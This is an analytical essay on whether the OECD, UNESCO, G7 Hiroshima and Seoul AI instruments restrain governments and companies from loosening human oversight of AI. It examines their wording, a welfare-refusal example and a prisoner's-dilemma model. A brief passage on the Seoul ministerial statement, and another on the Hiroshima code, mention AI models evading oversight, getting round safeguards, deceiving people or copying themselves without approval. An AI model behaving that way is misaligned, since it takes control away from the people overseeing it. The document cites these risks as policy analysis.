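# Non-binding international AI instruments as minimum standards for human oversight

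## What would make a non-binding instrument a floor for human oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can monitor an AI system, review or reverse its decisions, and stop it, and that there is public supervision of those who run it. Some laws require it, for instance by letting people ask a human to review a computer's decision to refuse them credit. Since 2019, governments and companies have also endorsed oversight in four international texts that no court can enforce: the AI Principles of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with 38 member countries), the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI of UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture), the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

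Human oversight takes time and money. An insurer that lets software settle claims unchecked can answer in seconds and employ fewer people. A government that drops the duty to check may attract firms that found it a burden. Its neighbours must then choose between keeping their own rule and keeping the investment, and each may drop the rule even though all would have preferred that everyone keep it. How often this happens is an empirical question, and some firms may prefer a country whose rules the public trusts, but fear of this outcome is a main reason for wanting an international minimum.

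A non-binding minimum standard for human oversight is a floor if a jurisdiction or company does not go below it even when going lower would bring a competitive advantage. If a country keeps human review of visa refusals because nobody there ever wanted to abolish it, the country has a rule, but there is no evidence yet that the rule is a floor.

Governments are still seeking agreements of this kind. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a G20 deal on the subject in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). How much to expect from another agreement depends partly on what the existing ones have done.

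### Forms of oversight, and how governments loosen them

People can oversee a machine in several ways, and a law may require one without the others. One is approval before an action, as when accounting software prepares a payment but sends it only after a clerk approves. Another is monitoring with the power to intervene, as when a driver lets the car keep its lane but watches the road with hands near the wheel. A third is review after a decision. If a bank's software refuses a loan and the applicant complains, an employee reads the file and may reverse the refusal. A stop mechanism, such as the red button beside a warehouse robot, is cruder. Public supervision is less direct. An inspectorate demands a hospital's records on the software that ranks its emergency patients, and can order the hospital to change it.

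These forms of oversight place different burdens on an organisation, so some are more tempting to cut than others. Approval slows every action. Monitoring needs a person who stays alert through long periods when nothing happens. Review after a decision takes staff time only when somebody complains, though by then the harm may be done. A stop button causes little disruption until someone has to press it and halt a service that customers depend on. Approval in particular becomes more burdensome as software carries out longer chains of work by itself, and such software is already common among organisations that report on their practices. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of 31 such organisations build or deploy AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

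Loosening a requirement of human oversight means repealing, narrowing, delaying or ceasing to enforce it. A parliament might repeal the right to a human review of automated benefit decisions, keep the right only for disability benefits, or delay its start by two years. It might also leave the law unchanged but cut the regulator's staff until inspections stop. A company loosens a requirement when it deletes from its own safety policy the promise that a named person will sign off on each release. Not every loosening is a mistake. Some review duties produce little more than a clerk approving hundreds of decisions a day without examining them, and a legislature can have good reasons for dropping such duties. Evidence that an instrument prevented a loosening therefore does not show that it should have.

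### Soft law

Written international commitments that are not legally binding go by the name of soft law. The OECD has a fairly exact scheme for its own. Its Council, the organisation's decision-making body, can adopt a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain, or a Recommendation, which binds nobody. In a note at the end of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisation describes Recommendations as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents will do their best to implement them. (An adherent is a state, or the European Union, that has accepted the Recommendation. States outside the OECD can become adherents too.)

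UNESCO chose a similar status for its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). The General Conference recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislative or other measures may be required and in keeping with each state's constitutional practice. So UNESCO foresaw that states might need to pass laws, and let them decide whether to do so.

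Unlike a non-binding instrument, a treaty places legal duties on the states that ratify it once it is in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Entry into force can be slow. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly was still urging states to ratify the treaty so that it could take effect, in a draft resolution that the French parliamentarian Marietta Karamanli (2026) presented in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*.

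"Do their best" is a hard standard to fail, because a government that abolishes a review duty can say it is still doing its best by other means, and no tribunal will rule on that claim. A Recommendation can only discourage governments from loosening oversight if people raise it at the right moment and others care when they do. The OECD Council also had the market in mind, since it wrote in the preamble that it hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter".

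### The four instruments

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed that day, 36 of them members. According to Agence Europe, the signatories included the United States but not China. The Council updated the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and revised the text more broadly on 3 May 2024. By December 2023, according to a report on the website of the Austrian Federal Chancellery, all 38 members and eight other states (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine) had adhered. The OECD now gives the number of adherents as 47, but it may be 48, because the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the membership. The first half of the Recommendation sets out principles for everyone who builds or runs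 AI, and the second half recommends national policies to governments.

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It has the widest reach of the four because it applies to all member states, which numbered 194 in July 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025) and include China. The United States withdrew in 2017, so it was absent when the others adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023 and will leave again at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). From January 2027, an American legislator who wants to cite an international standard against looser oversight rules can use the OECD's, but hardly UNESCO's.

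The Hiroshima code dates from 30 October 2023, when the leaders of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the European Union taking part) welcomed it in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on organisations that develop advanced AI to commit to it. Governments wrote it for companies and other developers to follow. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions, from testing for risks to protecting personal data. The G7 presented them as voluntary guidance while governments develop more lasting rules, and allowed each jurisdiction to implement them in its own way. At the G7's request, the OECD then built a voluntary questionnaire on the eleven actions, the Hiroshima reporting framework, and tried it out in mid-2024,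 according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

Companies themselves made the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, convened by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework explaining which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level. In *Historic first*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany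 them.

Only the OECD and UNESCO texts, then, concern what governments do as lawmakers. UNESCO expressly addresses states both as users and developers of AI and as the authorities that write the rules. The G7 reminds states in the Hiroshima code of their duties under human rights law, but those duties already existed. A parliament that repeals a right to human review breaks no promise in the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments, because it made none there. At most, these two texts could affect lawmaking indirectly. One minister might defend an oversight law because companies have already accepted its substance, while another might call it superfluous for the same reason.

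### A test for restraint

An instrument has restrained a loosening if it helped to stop, narrow or delay it. Four things need to be true before anyone can credit it with that:

1. Someone proposed a loosening.
2. A person or body with a say in the decision invoked the instrument against the proposal.
3. The decision-makers then dropped, narrowed or delayed the proposal.
4. No binding rule or other pressure explains their retreat better.

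A labour ministry might want to let employers dismiss staff solely on the basis of a software score, where the law now requires a manager to decide. Its plan becomes a proposal once it publishes a draft bill. A trade union's protest quoting the OECD Principles would not be enough, since the union has no vote, but it would be enough if the chair of the parliamentary committee took up the argument and refused to schedule the bill. If the ministry then gave way on dismissals but kept the software score for allocating shifts, that narrowing would count. But if the ministry's lawyers had warned a week earlier that the bill would breach a binding data protection law, their warning would explain the retreat better than the chair's speech, and the retreat should not be attributed to the Principles.

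The requirement that somebody with a say invoke the instrument exists because citing these texts is common and easy. The OECD's list of official documents that draw on its AI work includes a 2024 guide in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the OECD's definition of "AI actors". The OECD's work influenced the vocabulary of rule-making there, but nobody was trying to weaken anything at the time. The draft resolution that Karamanli presented invites states to keep their AI rules in line with the OECD Principles, and to ensure that no seriously adverse decision on hiring, pay or dismissal rests solely on an automated system. This directly concerns human oversight, but the assembly has no vote on any national bill, and the committee was not responding to one.

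The instrument must also have been cited against the loosening of human oversight. A minister who wants fewer checks can also quote the OECD Recommendation, because in it the Council recommends that governments review and adapt their regulatory frameworks to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI.

Whether something else explains the retreat better is a matter of judgement. Political decisions rarely have one cause, so the instrument need not have been the only one. If it changed two votes on a committee and the threat of a strike changed five, it contributed as long as those two votes were needed. The condition rules out a retreat that would have happened at the same time and in the same form without the instrument. Politicians' public reasons are weak evidence on this, because a minister who backs down because of a strike threat may prefer to cite the OECD. Drafts, internal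 advice and the order of events are better evidence.

The same test applies to companies, with a director or safety committee in place of the legislator. But parliaments publish their debates, while a company may publish a revised safety policy without saying who argued over it. Failing to find restraint is therefore weaker evidence of its absence in a company than in a parliament.

The main objection to this test is that it misses proposals that were never made. A floor is most effective when nobody tries to go below it. For example, an official might think of abolishing human review, remember that the government has signed up to the OECD Principles, and drop the idea before proposing it. The test starts from proposals that somebody did make, which the instrument had already failed to deter, so it will tend to understate the instruments' effect.

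Indirect evidence could partly make up for this. The best would be an internal document, such as an options memo or an impact assessment, in which officials consider loosening oversight requirements and reject the idea because of the instrument. Testimony from former officials would also help, but less, because people tend to remember their motives as better than they were. If adherents loosened their requirements less often than similar states that had not adhered, or if a state changed course after joining or leaving, that would suggest a hidden effect. But governments choose whether to adhere, and those that already favor human oversight are more likely to do so. The American departure from UNESCO will not settle much either, because the United States spent only three years as a member under the Recommendation and many other things changed in American AI policy over the same period.

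Another possible sign of a floor is that countries' rules cluster at a common minimum. The law firm White & Case thinks the OECD, UN and G7 principles should encourage consistency among members but do not seem to have done so in practice. This is only weak evidence against a hidden effect, because it is a practitioner's impression of AI rules in general, and countries can all respect a floor while differing greatly above it.

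Debates over the proposals that do come forward are better evidence. An instrument strong enough to stop officials from proposing looser oversight should at least come up when others propose it. If governments repeatedly and openly propose to loosen oversight and nobody in the debate mentions the OECD or UNESCO texts, it is hard to believe that those texts are deterring other officials from doing the same.

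## What do the four texts say about human oversight?

A legislator who wants to use one of these texts against a proposal for looser oversight needs a passage that the proposal contradicts. The OECD and UNESCO texts both contain passages on human oversight. The G7's Hiroshima code and the companies' Seoul commitments have no such passage, and the words "human oversight" appear in neither, so anyone citing them has to argue from what they imply.

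### The OECD Principles

Two of the OECD's principles cover human oversight. In principle 1.2(b), the OECD Council asks AI actors to implement safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle, which includes deploying or operating it, so a benefits agency that buys scoring software is an AI actor, just like the firm that wrote it. Under principle 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways.

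A bank has a "capacity" for oversight if one employee has the authority to reverse any loan refusal, even if she never reverses one. The Council also did not specify which form of oversight an organisation should choose, so approval, monitoring and later review all qualify. Because oversight follows the words "such as", it is only an example of a safeguard, and an insurer could say that testing its software for bias every month is enough.

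The OECD principles also qualify their requirements. Safeguards under principle 1.2(b) should be appropriate to the context and "consistent with the state of the art", and the mechanisms in principle 1.4(b) should exist "as appropriate". Some qualification is unavoidable in a text that covers everything from spam filters to surgical robots, because it would make no sense to have a person approve the deletion of each spam message. But the organisation that runs the system makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, and nobody at the OECD has the job of correcting it. The reference to the state of the art raises the standard as monitoring tools improve, but it also excuses operators whose systems nobody yet knows how to monitor well.

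The flexibility is deliberate. It lets governments fit the Principles to their national circumstances at a manageable pace, according to *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 revision.

Principle 1.3(iv) supports review after a decision, though less directly. AI actors should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The Council did not specify who should hear the challenge, so in principle another program could hear it.

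### What the OECD changed in 2024

Until May 2024, the OECD (2024) principles used the phrase "capacity for human determination" in principle 1.2(b) and had no clause on overriding systems. On its website, the OECD explained human determination as a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. Oversight is a wider term because it also covers someone who watches a screen and can intervene but does not determine any particular case.

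The OECD probably did not mean to lower the standard. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, count the replacement among the substantial amendments to principle 1.2, but the OECD leaves it out of its own summary of the revision. In a report to the Council shortly before the ministers met, the OECD (2024) discussed the new phrase only as a response to misuse and did not explain why it removed "determination". It suggested that AI actors should have safeguards, including human agency and oversight, against the accidental or deliberate use of AI systems for purposes they were not designed for.

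Removing "human determination" is only a modest loss. Like its replacement, the phrase was only an example of a safeguard, with the same two qualifiers, and the OECD's explanation of the principle already referred to human intervention and oversight. Still, opponents of fully automated decisions can no longer point to a phrase that gave a person a role in the decision itself.

The override clause, on the other hand, is a gain for oversight. In the same report, the OECD linked it to discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain convened in November 2023. This is in some tension with the blog post, according to which the Principles address tangible risks rather than hypothetical scenarios. Oddly, the clause itself does not mention people, so an automatic cut-out that shuts down a faulty system without telling anyone would satisfy its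 literal wording. The OECD adds that the overriding, repairing or decommissioning should happen "by human interaction" only in the background note that accompanies the Recommendation, and the note does not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries.

A smaller change affects people who contest a decision. Before the revision, the OECD said they should be able to base their challenge on plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision. It now calls for plain information to help people understand an output, and only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge the output should receive information that enables them to do so, but the text no longer says that this information must be plain. Giardini and Fritz describe the opposite shift, but a comparison of the two versions contradicts them. A claimant who cannot learn why the software refused her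 will find it harder to persuade a human reviewer, if there is one.

The OECD lists no revision after May 2024, so this wording is current.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's text is more detailed and keeps the term "human determination", which the OECD dropped. Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" where a decision has an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or may involve life and death. The word "final" allows software to prepare the decision. A city could let a program rank unsafe buildings for demolition, but an official would have to order each demolition. The paragraph refers to decisions that "are understood" to have such an impact, but it doesn't specify who judges whether an impact is difficult to reverse, which leaves an agency some room to judge its own decisions harmless.

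Under paragraph 35, member states should make sure that a person or existing legal entity can be held ethically and legally responsible for an AI system at every stage of its life. From this UNESCO concludes that human oversight means public oversight, as appropriate, as well as oversight by individuals. However, responsibility does not guarantee oversight, because a company is a legal entity and can be liable for every refusal its software issues even though no employee has seen one. A government might also argue that a strong inspectorate makes individual reviewers unnecessary, but UNESCO's wording suggests that it wanted public oversight in addition to them.

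In paragraph 36, UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI systems because the systems are effective. Humans decide whether to cede control "in limited contexts", and they keep ultimate responsibility. The paragraph therefore permits delegation as well as limiting it. A government that lets software issue parking fines has made the kind of choice UNESCO describes, and it is unclear how many such contexts a government can add before they stop being limited. UNESCO adds that life and death decisions should not, "as a rule", go to AI systems. That phrase implies exceptions, while paragraph 26 contains none, so a defence ministry could cite paragraph 36 to justify delegating such a decision and its critics could cite paragraph 26 to oppose it.

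The firmest wording is on health care. Under paragraph 123(e), member states that regulate medical AI should ensure that humans "always" take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist them. The paragraph does not qualify this with "as appropriate". A state that let software renew prescriptions without a clinician would have trouble reconciling this with the paragraph, because renewing a prescription is a decision to continue a treatment.

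Some less prominent paragraphs are just as useful to a defender of human review. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to learn the reasons for decisions that affect their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision". This is the closest the four texts come to an ordinary legal right of review, in which an identifiable person hears the complaint and can change the result. Courts that use AI should have safeguards that guarantee human oversight (paragraph 63), and someone dealing with a system that imitates a human should be able to refuse to deal with it and ask for a real person (paragraph 127).

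In paragraph 120, UNESCO also asks companies from countries with ethical standards on AI to respect those standards when they export to or operate in countries that have none. This is the closest the four texts come to a rule against countries undercutting each other's standards. It does not help when the home country lowers its own standards, because its companies are then asked to meet only those lower standards abroad.

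UNESCO expected its principles to conflict with one another, and paragraph 11 recommends a contextual assessment when they do. A ministry could argue, for instance, that software treats applicants more equally than tired caseworkers do, so fairness should take priority over human oversight. Any limit on human rights must still have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

### The Hiroshima code

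The G7 meant the code's eleven actions to build on the OECD Principles, but the Principles did not yet include the override clause when the G7 issued the code in October 2023.

Actions 1, 2 and 5 are the most relevant to oversight. Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including the risks that a model could control physical systems, copy itself or train other models. Testing for self-copying helps people keep the ability to stop a model, which is hard once it has copied itself onto other people's servers. However, developers commit only to "devote attention" to these risks as appropriate. The G7 also asks them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, which helps anyone who later investigates a failure.

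Action 2 is the closest the code comes to a duty to monitor. After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take appropriate action. The G7 does not ask that a person do this monitoring or be able to switch the system off. Under Action 5, developers should adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk, and make sure that staff know their duties. A company could comply by setting up a risk committee that meets twice a year and never reviews individual outputs.

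Actions 3 and 4 help outsiders supervise developers. Under action 3, developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, and how they tested them, clearly enough for users to interpret the output. Under action 4, they should share information on risks and incidents with governments, researchers and one another. These actions give the public and the authorities information, but no power to order changes.

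The rest of the code relates to oversight only indirectly, if at all. Action 6 covers security, including the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy). A developer cannot shut down a stolen copy, so security helps developers keep control of their systems. Action 7 covers watermarks and labels, which are relevant because people who do not know they are dealing with AI are unlikely to ask for a human. Safety research under action 8 and technical standards under action 10 could include work on oversight, but the G7 does not mention it. Action 9, on using AI for problems such as climate change, and action 11, on protecting personal data and intellectual property, have no clear connection to oversight.

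The G7's strongest language comes before its list of eleven actions. Organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and the G7 calls such systems "not acceptable". This limit covers a lack of human oversight only when it creates a substantial risk. A developer could arguably carry out all eleven actions and still sell a system that its buyers cannot interrupt, if it had judged the risk to be low. Developers can describe their practices in the voluntary questionnaire, and the OECD (2026) launched a second version of it on 28 May 2026.

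### The Seoul commitments

Of the eight numbered commitments in the text that the UK government published, the second and fourth are the important ones for human control. In commitment II, the companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to them. In commitment IV, they promise to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all.

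The companies "commit" that people will stop something, whereas the OECD and UNESCO mostly wrote "should". But this commitment covers only the decision whether to go ahead with a model. No company promised that a person would approve the model's actions once it is in use, or be able to interrupt them.

Each company also sets its own thresholds. It should seek input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, and define the thresholds so that assessors can tell whether a model has crossed them. A company might set thresholds for help with biological weapons and for cyberattacks, but none for a loss of human control. That could be a poor choice, but the company could argue that it had kept its commitments.

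The other commitments mostly concern management and disclosure. Companies will assess risks over a model's life cycle (I), explain how they will mitigate them (III), invest in getting better at this (V), and assign roles and resources for the work (VI), so somebody inside the company should be answerable. The commitments offer less to outsiders. Companies will publish how they carry out these measures (VII), except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's compliance (VIII), so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

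The companies' approaches also "may evolve", provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons. The other three texts have no such rule. Since the rule requires only disclosure, a company may weaken its framework as long as it explains the change publicly. How far it may go is uncertain. The text describes the eight commitments as the details of the companies' approaches, and on a generous reading only the three general outcomes above them are fixed: effective risk management, accountability and appropriate transparency.

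The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. As better models appear, an older model can drop out of scope while millions of people still use it. The UK government has recorded no change to the wording since May 2024.

### The ministers' statement from Seoul

Governments did address oversight by name in Seoul, in a statement dated 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union listed "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of AI safety and security. They also recognised that a model could pose severe risks through an ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", such as by getting round safeguards,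 manipulating and deceiving, or copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. They noted the need to work with developers on safeguards, such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight.

The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, lists evasion of human oversight, alongside help with chemical or biological weapons, as an example of a severe risk. The ministers were describing a system that escapes checks people have set up. Evasion in this sense doesn't cover a parliament abolishing those checks. The statement's general principle of meaningful oversight is therefore more relevant to lawmaking than its better-known passage on evasion.

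In commitment II, the companies accept that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. The ministerial statement may not count as such an agreement, because lawyers normally use "party" for treaties and the ministers did not sign one. If it did count, companies whose governments joined the statement, such as the American ones, would have good reason to set a threshold for evasion of oversight. This would not apply to Zhipu.ai, because China did not join.

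### A comparison

| Text | Addressee | Strength of the verb | Main qualifiers | Systems covered | Does anything forbid going backwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | AI actors, and adherents as promoters of the principles | "Should" | "Such as", "as appropriate", "consistent with the state of the art" | All AI systems, under a broad definition | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states as lawmakers and users of AI, and other AI actors | Mostly "should", with "always" for diagnosis and treatment | "As appropriate", "as a rule", "in limited contexts" | AI systems in general, without a single fixed definition | No, though changes to AI laws must respect existing human rights obligations |
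| G7 Hiroshima code | Organisations that develop advanced AI | "Should", "are encouraged to", sometimes "commit" | "As appropriate", "where feasible", in proportion to risk | The most advanced systems, including foundation models and generative AI | No |
| Seoul commitments | The companies that signed | "Will" and "commit" | "As appropriate", "in the extreme", "if at all" | Frontier AI only | No, but a company that changes its approach must publish its reasons |
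| Seoul ministerial statement | The governments that joined, with encouragement to all relevant actors | "Recognize", "encourage" | "Such as", "appropriate" | AI in general for the principle of oversight, frontier AI for evasion | No |

The texts use their strongest verbs where their scope is narrowest. Companies used "will" about the severe risks of a small number of frontier models, while the passages that cover a hospital's triage software or a bank's credit score use "should".

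None of the four texts contains a non-regression clause, which is a promise not to weaken existing protection. Trade agreements often include one for labour and environmental law. The closest provision is paragraph 61 of the UNESCO text, which says that amendments to national AI laws must comply with states' human rights obligations, but those obligations already bind the states.

A minimum standard does not strictly need such a clause, because a country whose rules are far above the minimum can relax them somewhat and still be above it. But people need to be able to tell where the minimum is, and the qualifiers make that difficult. One country may comply with principle 1.2(b) by assigning a caseworker to every file, and another by having a manager read a monthly error report. If the first country switches to monthly reports, it loosens oversight a great deal but can still say that it follows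 the OECD Principles.

### An example: automated refusals of welfare benefits

Suppose a country's law requires an official to examine every housing benefit refusal that the agency's software produces before the agency sends it. Parliament repeals this rule, so the software now sends refusals directly. A claimant who disagrees can go to court, where a case takes nine months. The country adheres to the OECD Recommendation and belongs to UNESCO, and its minister joined the Seoul statement.

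Under the OECD Principles, the repeal is a departure only if the remaining safeguards are inadequate. The agency's managers can still correct a decision or switch the software off, so they have a capacity for oversight and a means of overriding the system. A critic would reply that when people may lose their homes, oversight appropriate to the context means that a person reads the file. The ministry could respond that it now monitors the error rate instead of prescribing a method. It could cite a sentence the OECD Council added in 2024 to recommend "outcome-based approaches" that give governments flexibility in how they reach their goals. Both readings are reasonable. The ministry's case would be much weaker if the agency had also given up the power to correct its software's decisions.

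The Principles may not even apply to a program that only compares a claimant's income with a legal limit. Under the OECD's definition, which the EU borrowed for its AI Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and such a program may not infer anything.

The critic has a stronger case under the UNESCO Recommendation. Paragraph 62 lists welfare among the uses that are sensitive for human rights, and paragraph 38 calls for a designated staff member to whom people can make submissions. The claimant in this example can go only to a judge, who can hardly be considered a member of the agency's staff, so the arrangement falls short of paragraph 38. The repeal would have been consistent with that paragraph if parliament had replaced the automatic check with a right to a staff review on request.

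Paragraph 26 is harder to apply. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit later, with interest, but a family evicted in the meantime does not get its flat back. Whether a refusal is difficult to reverse therefore depends on how many claimants lose their homes while they wait. The ministry could call housing benefit one of the limited contexts in which humans may choose to cede control, and could add that for welfare systems paragraph 62 requires only that oversight authorities monitor the social and economic effects. On balance, the repeal looks like a departure from the UNESCO Recommendation, mainly because of paragraph 38, but that paragraph is voluntary, like all the others.

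Parliament made no promise in the Hiroshima code, but the repeal may reduce what developers should do under it. Under action 1, they should consider the risk that their systems lead to violations of applicable law, and after the repeal an unreviewed refusal no longer breaks the law. The Seoul commitments do not help the critic either. Even if the agency used a frontier model to make its decisions, the commitments would apply to the model's developer, and a wrongly refused housing benefit falls well short of the severe risks the companies had in mind.

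The critic can cite the ministerial statement's reference to meaningful human oversight. The minister can answer that the AI Seoul Summit governments, in the same document, welcomed automated procedures in public services and named welfare as one of the areas that would benefit.

Most of these answers depend on which other checks the country still has after the repeal, and how much harm a wrong refusal does before someone corrects it. If the software wrongly refuses one claimant in a thousand and staff correct the error within a week, the repeal may be defensible under all four texts. If it wrongly refuses one in ten and each of them waits nine months for a court, the repeal is hard to defend under the OECD's or UNESCO's text. A government that wants the repeal has little reason to collect figures on wrong refusals or how long they take to correct.

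A critic can more easily show that a government skipped a step than that an eviction is difficult to reverse. In paragraph 57, UNESCO recommends that public authorities carry out a transparent self-assessment of the AI systems they use or propose to use, including whether using AI is appropriate at all. If the ministry published no assessment before the software began refusing people with no one checking its decisions, the critic can point to that omission instead.

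## When can a promise without penalties restrain a competitor?

Pointing out that a ministry skipped a self-assessment hurts the ministry only if somebody reacts. With soft law, the reaction has to come from other governments, domestic voters and legislators, or firms deciding where to do business. The best measurements of how often they react are from finance, where governments have had non-binding standards since the late 1980s.

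### How soft law could change a decision

If a government breaks its word, others may trust it less when it next wants an agreement. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) lists this loss of reputation as one of three consequences of breaking an international commitment, along with retaliation and reciprocal non-compliance, in which the other parties stop complying too. The paper argues that breaking soft law has the same kinds of consequences as breaking a treaty, but smaller ones, so soft law restrains governments less.

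Governments often want milder consequences for breaking a promise. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states sign treaties to make a promise credible by staking their national reputation on it, and use informal agreements to avoid such a visible pledge. Informal agreements can still cover grave matters, as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis did. But a government that chose a Recommendation over a treaty has usually kept some room to change its mind, and its partners know that.

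Reputation also does little to deter breaches that nobody can prove. Guzman and Meyer point out that without a disinterested adjudicator, the injured state cannot credibly show that the other was at fault. A phrase like "as appropriate" makes fault even harder to show. Besides, a state has thousands of legal commitments, so its reputation for compliance is unlikely to depend on any one of them.

Some governments would keep a costly rule if they knew that their competitors were keeping theirs. They need information to reassure them. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, an analysis of nearly 200 treaties, describes the lack of information about performance as often a major barrier to cooperation. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it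 would not seek to ratify the treaty but would abide by it as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides followed its rules for several years. This condition was workable because they could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Human oversight of AI cannot be checked this way, since satellites cannot show how many caseworkers still read benefit files.

Soft law may matter more at home than abroad. An opposition legislator who calls a bill reckless has a stronger case if the same government endorsed the opposite principle at the OECD, because the minister then has to explain the change. This can work even if no foreign government cares. But campaigners seem to doubt that soft law helps them much. Guzman and Meyer cite Raustiala's argument that domestic groups generally demand binding agreements, partly because they think such agreements change what states do and partly because the process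 gives them more openings to influence policy. Judges may also use a non-binding text to interpret a binding rule, much as American courts consult the committee reports that accompany a statute, but the restraint then comes mostly from the binding rule.

Banks, insurers and foreign customers may also treat a country's poor compliance record as a sign of risk and take their business elsewhere, whether or not they care about the standard itself.

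How well a standard restrains competitors depends on more than whether it is binding. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as combining legal obligation, precise wording and delegation to a third party that interprets and applies the rules. An agreement can be soft because it lacks any one of these, so a non-binding standard can still be precise and have outside assessors who publish their findings. The OECD Principles are soft in all three respects.

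Sceptics think a high rate of compliance shows only that states chose easy promises, not that the promises influenced them, because states sign what they already do or intend to do. The qualifiers in the AI texts fit this view fairly well, since most governments could accept them without changing any laws. If the sceptics are right, a signature makes no difference once the rule becomes hard to keep.

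### A game in which loosening always pays

Suppose two jurisdictions, A and B, each decide whether to keep or loosen a requirement for human oversight. The invented payoffs below reflect everything a government cares about, including investment, public safety and votes. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A loosens** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

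If B keeps its rule, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by loosening it. If B loosens, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by loosening. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by loosening, and B is in the same position. Both therefore loosen and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by keeping their rules. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A report that B is keeping its rule does not help, because A would loosen anyway.

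Now suppose that, with probability *p*, somebody publicly identifies a loosening, and the government then suffers a loss *R* through damaged reputation, angry voters or departing investors. Loosening brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of *pR*, so keeping the promise is better only when *pR* exceeds 1.

Take *R* = 3. With *p* = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6, so A still does better by loosening. Against a partner that keeps its rule, it expects 3.4 rather than 3. With *p* = 0.8, the expected loss is 2.4, and loosening brings only 1.6. A does better by keeping its rule once *p* exceeds 1/3, so better monitoring changes the outcome here without a larger penalty. But if *R* is below 1, A does better by loosening even when exposure is certain.

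Although parliaments repeal laws in public, *p* is not always close to 1 for laws, because somebody has to identify a departure from the standard, and the vaguer the standard, the harder that is. The housing ministry's repeal was public, yet a critic could not say with confidence that it broke the OECD Principles. Other ways of loosening oversight are hard to notice at all. For example, the loss of a third of a regulator's inspectors may appear only as a line in a budget.

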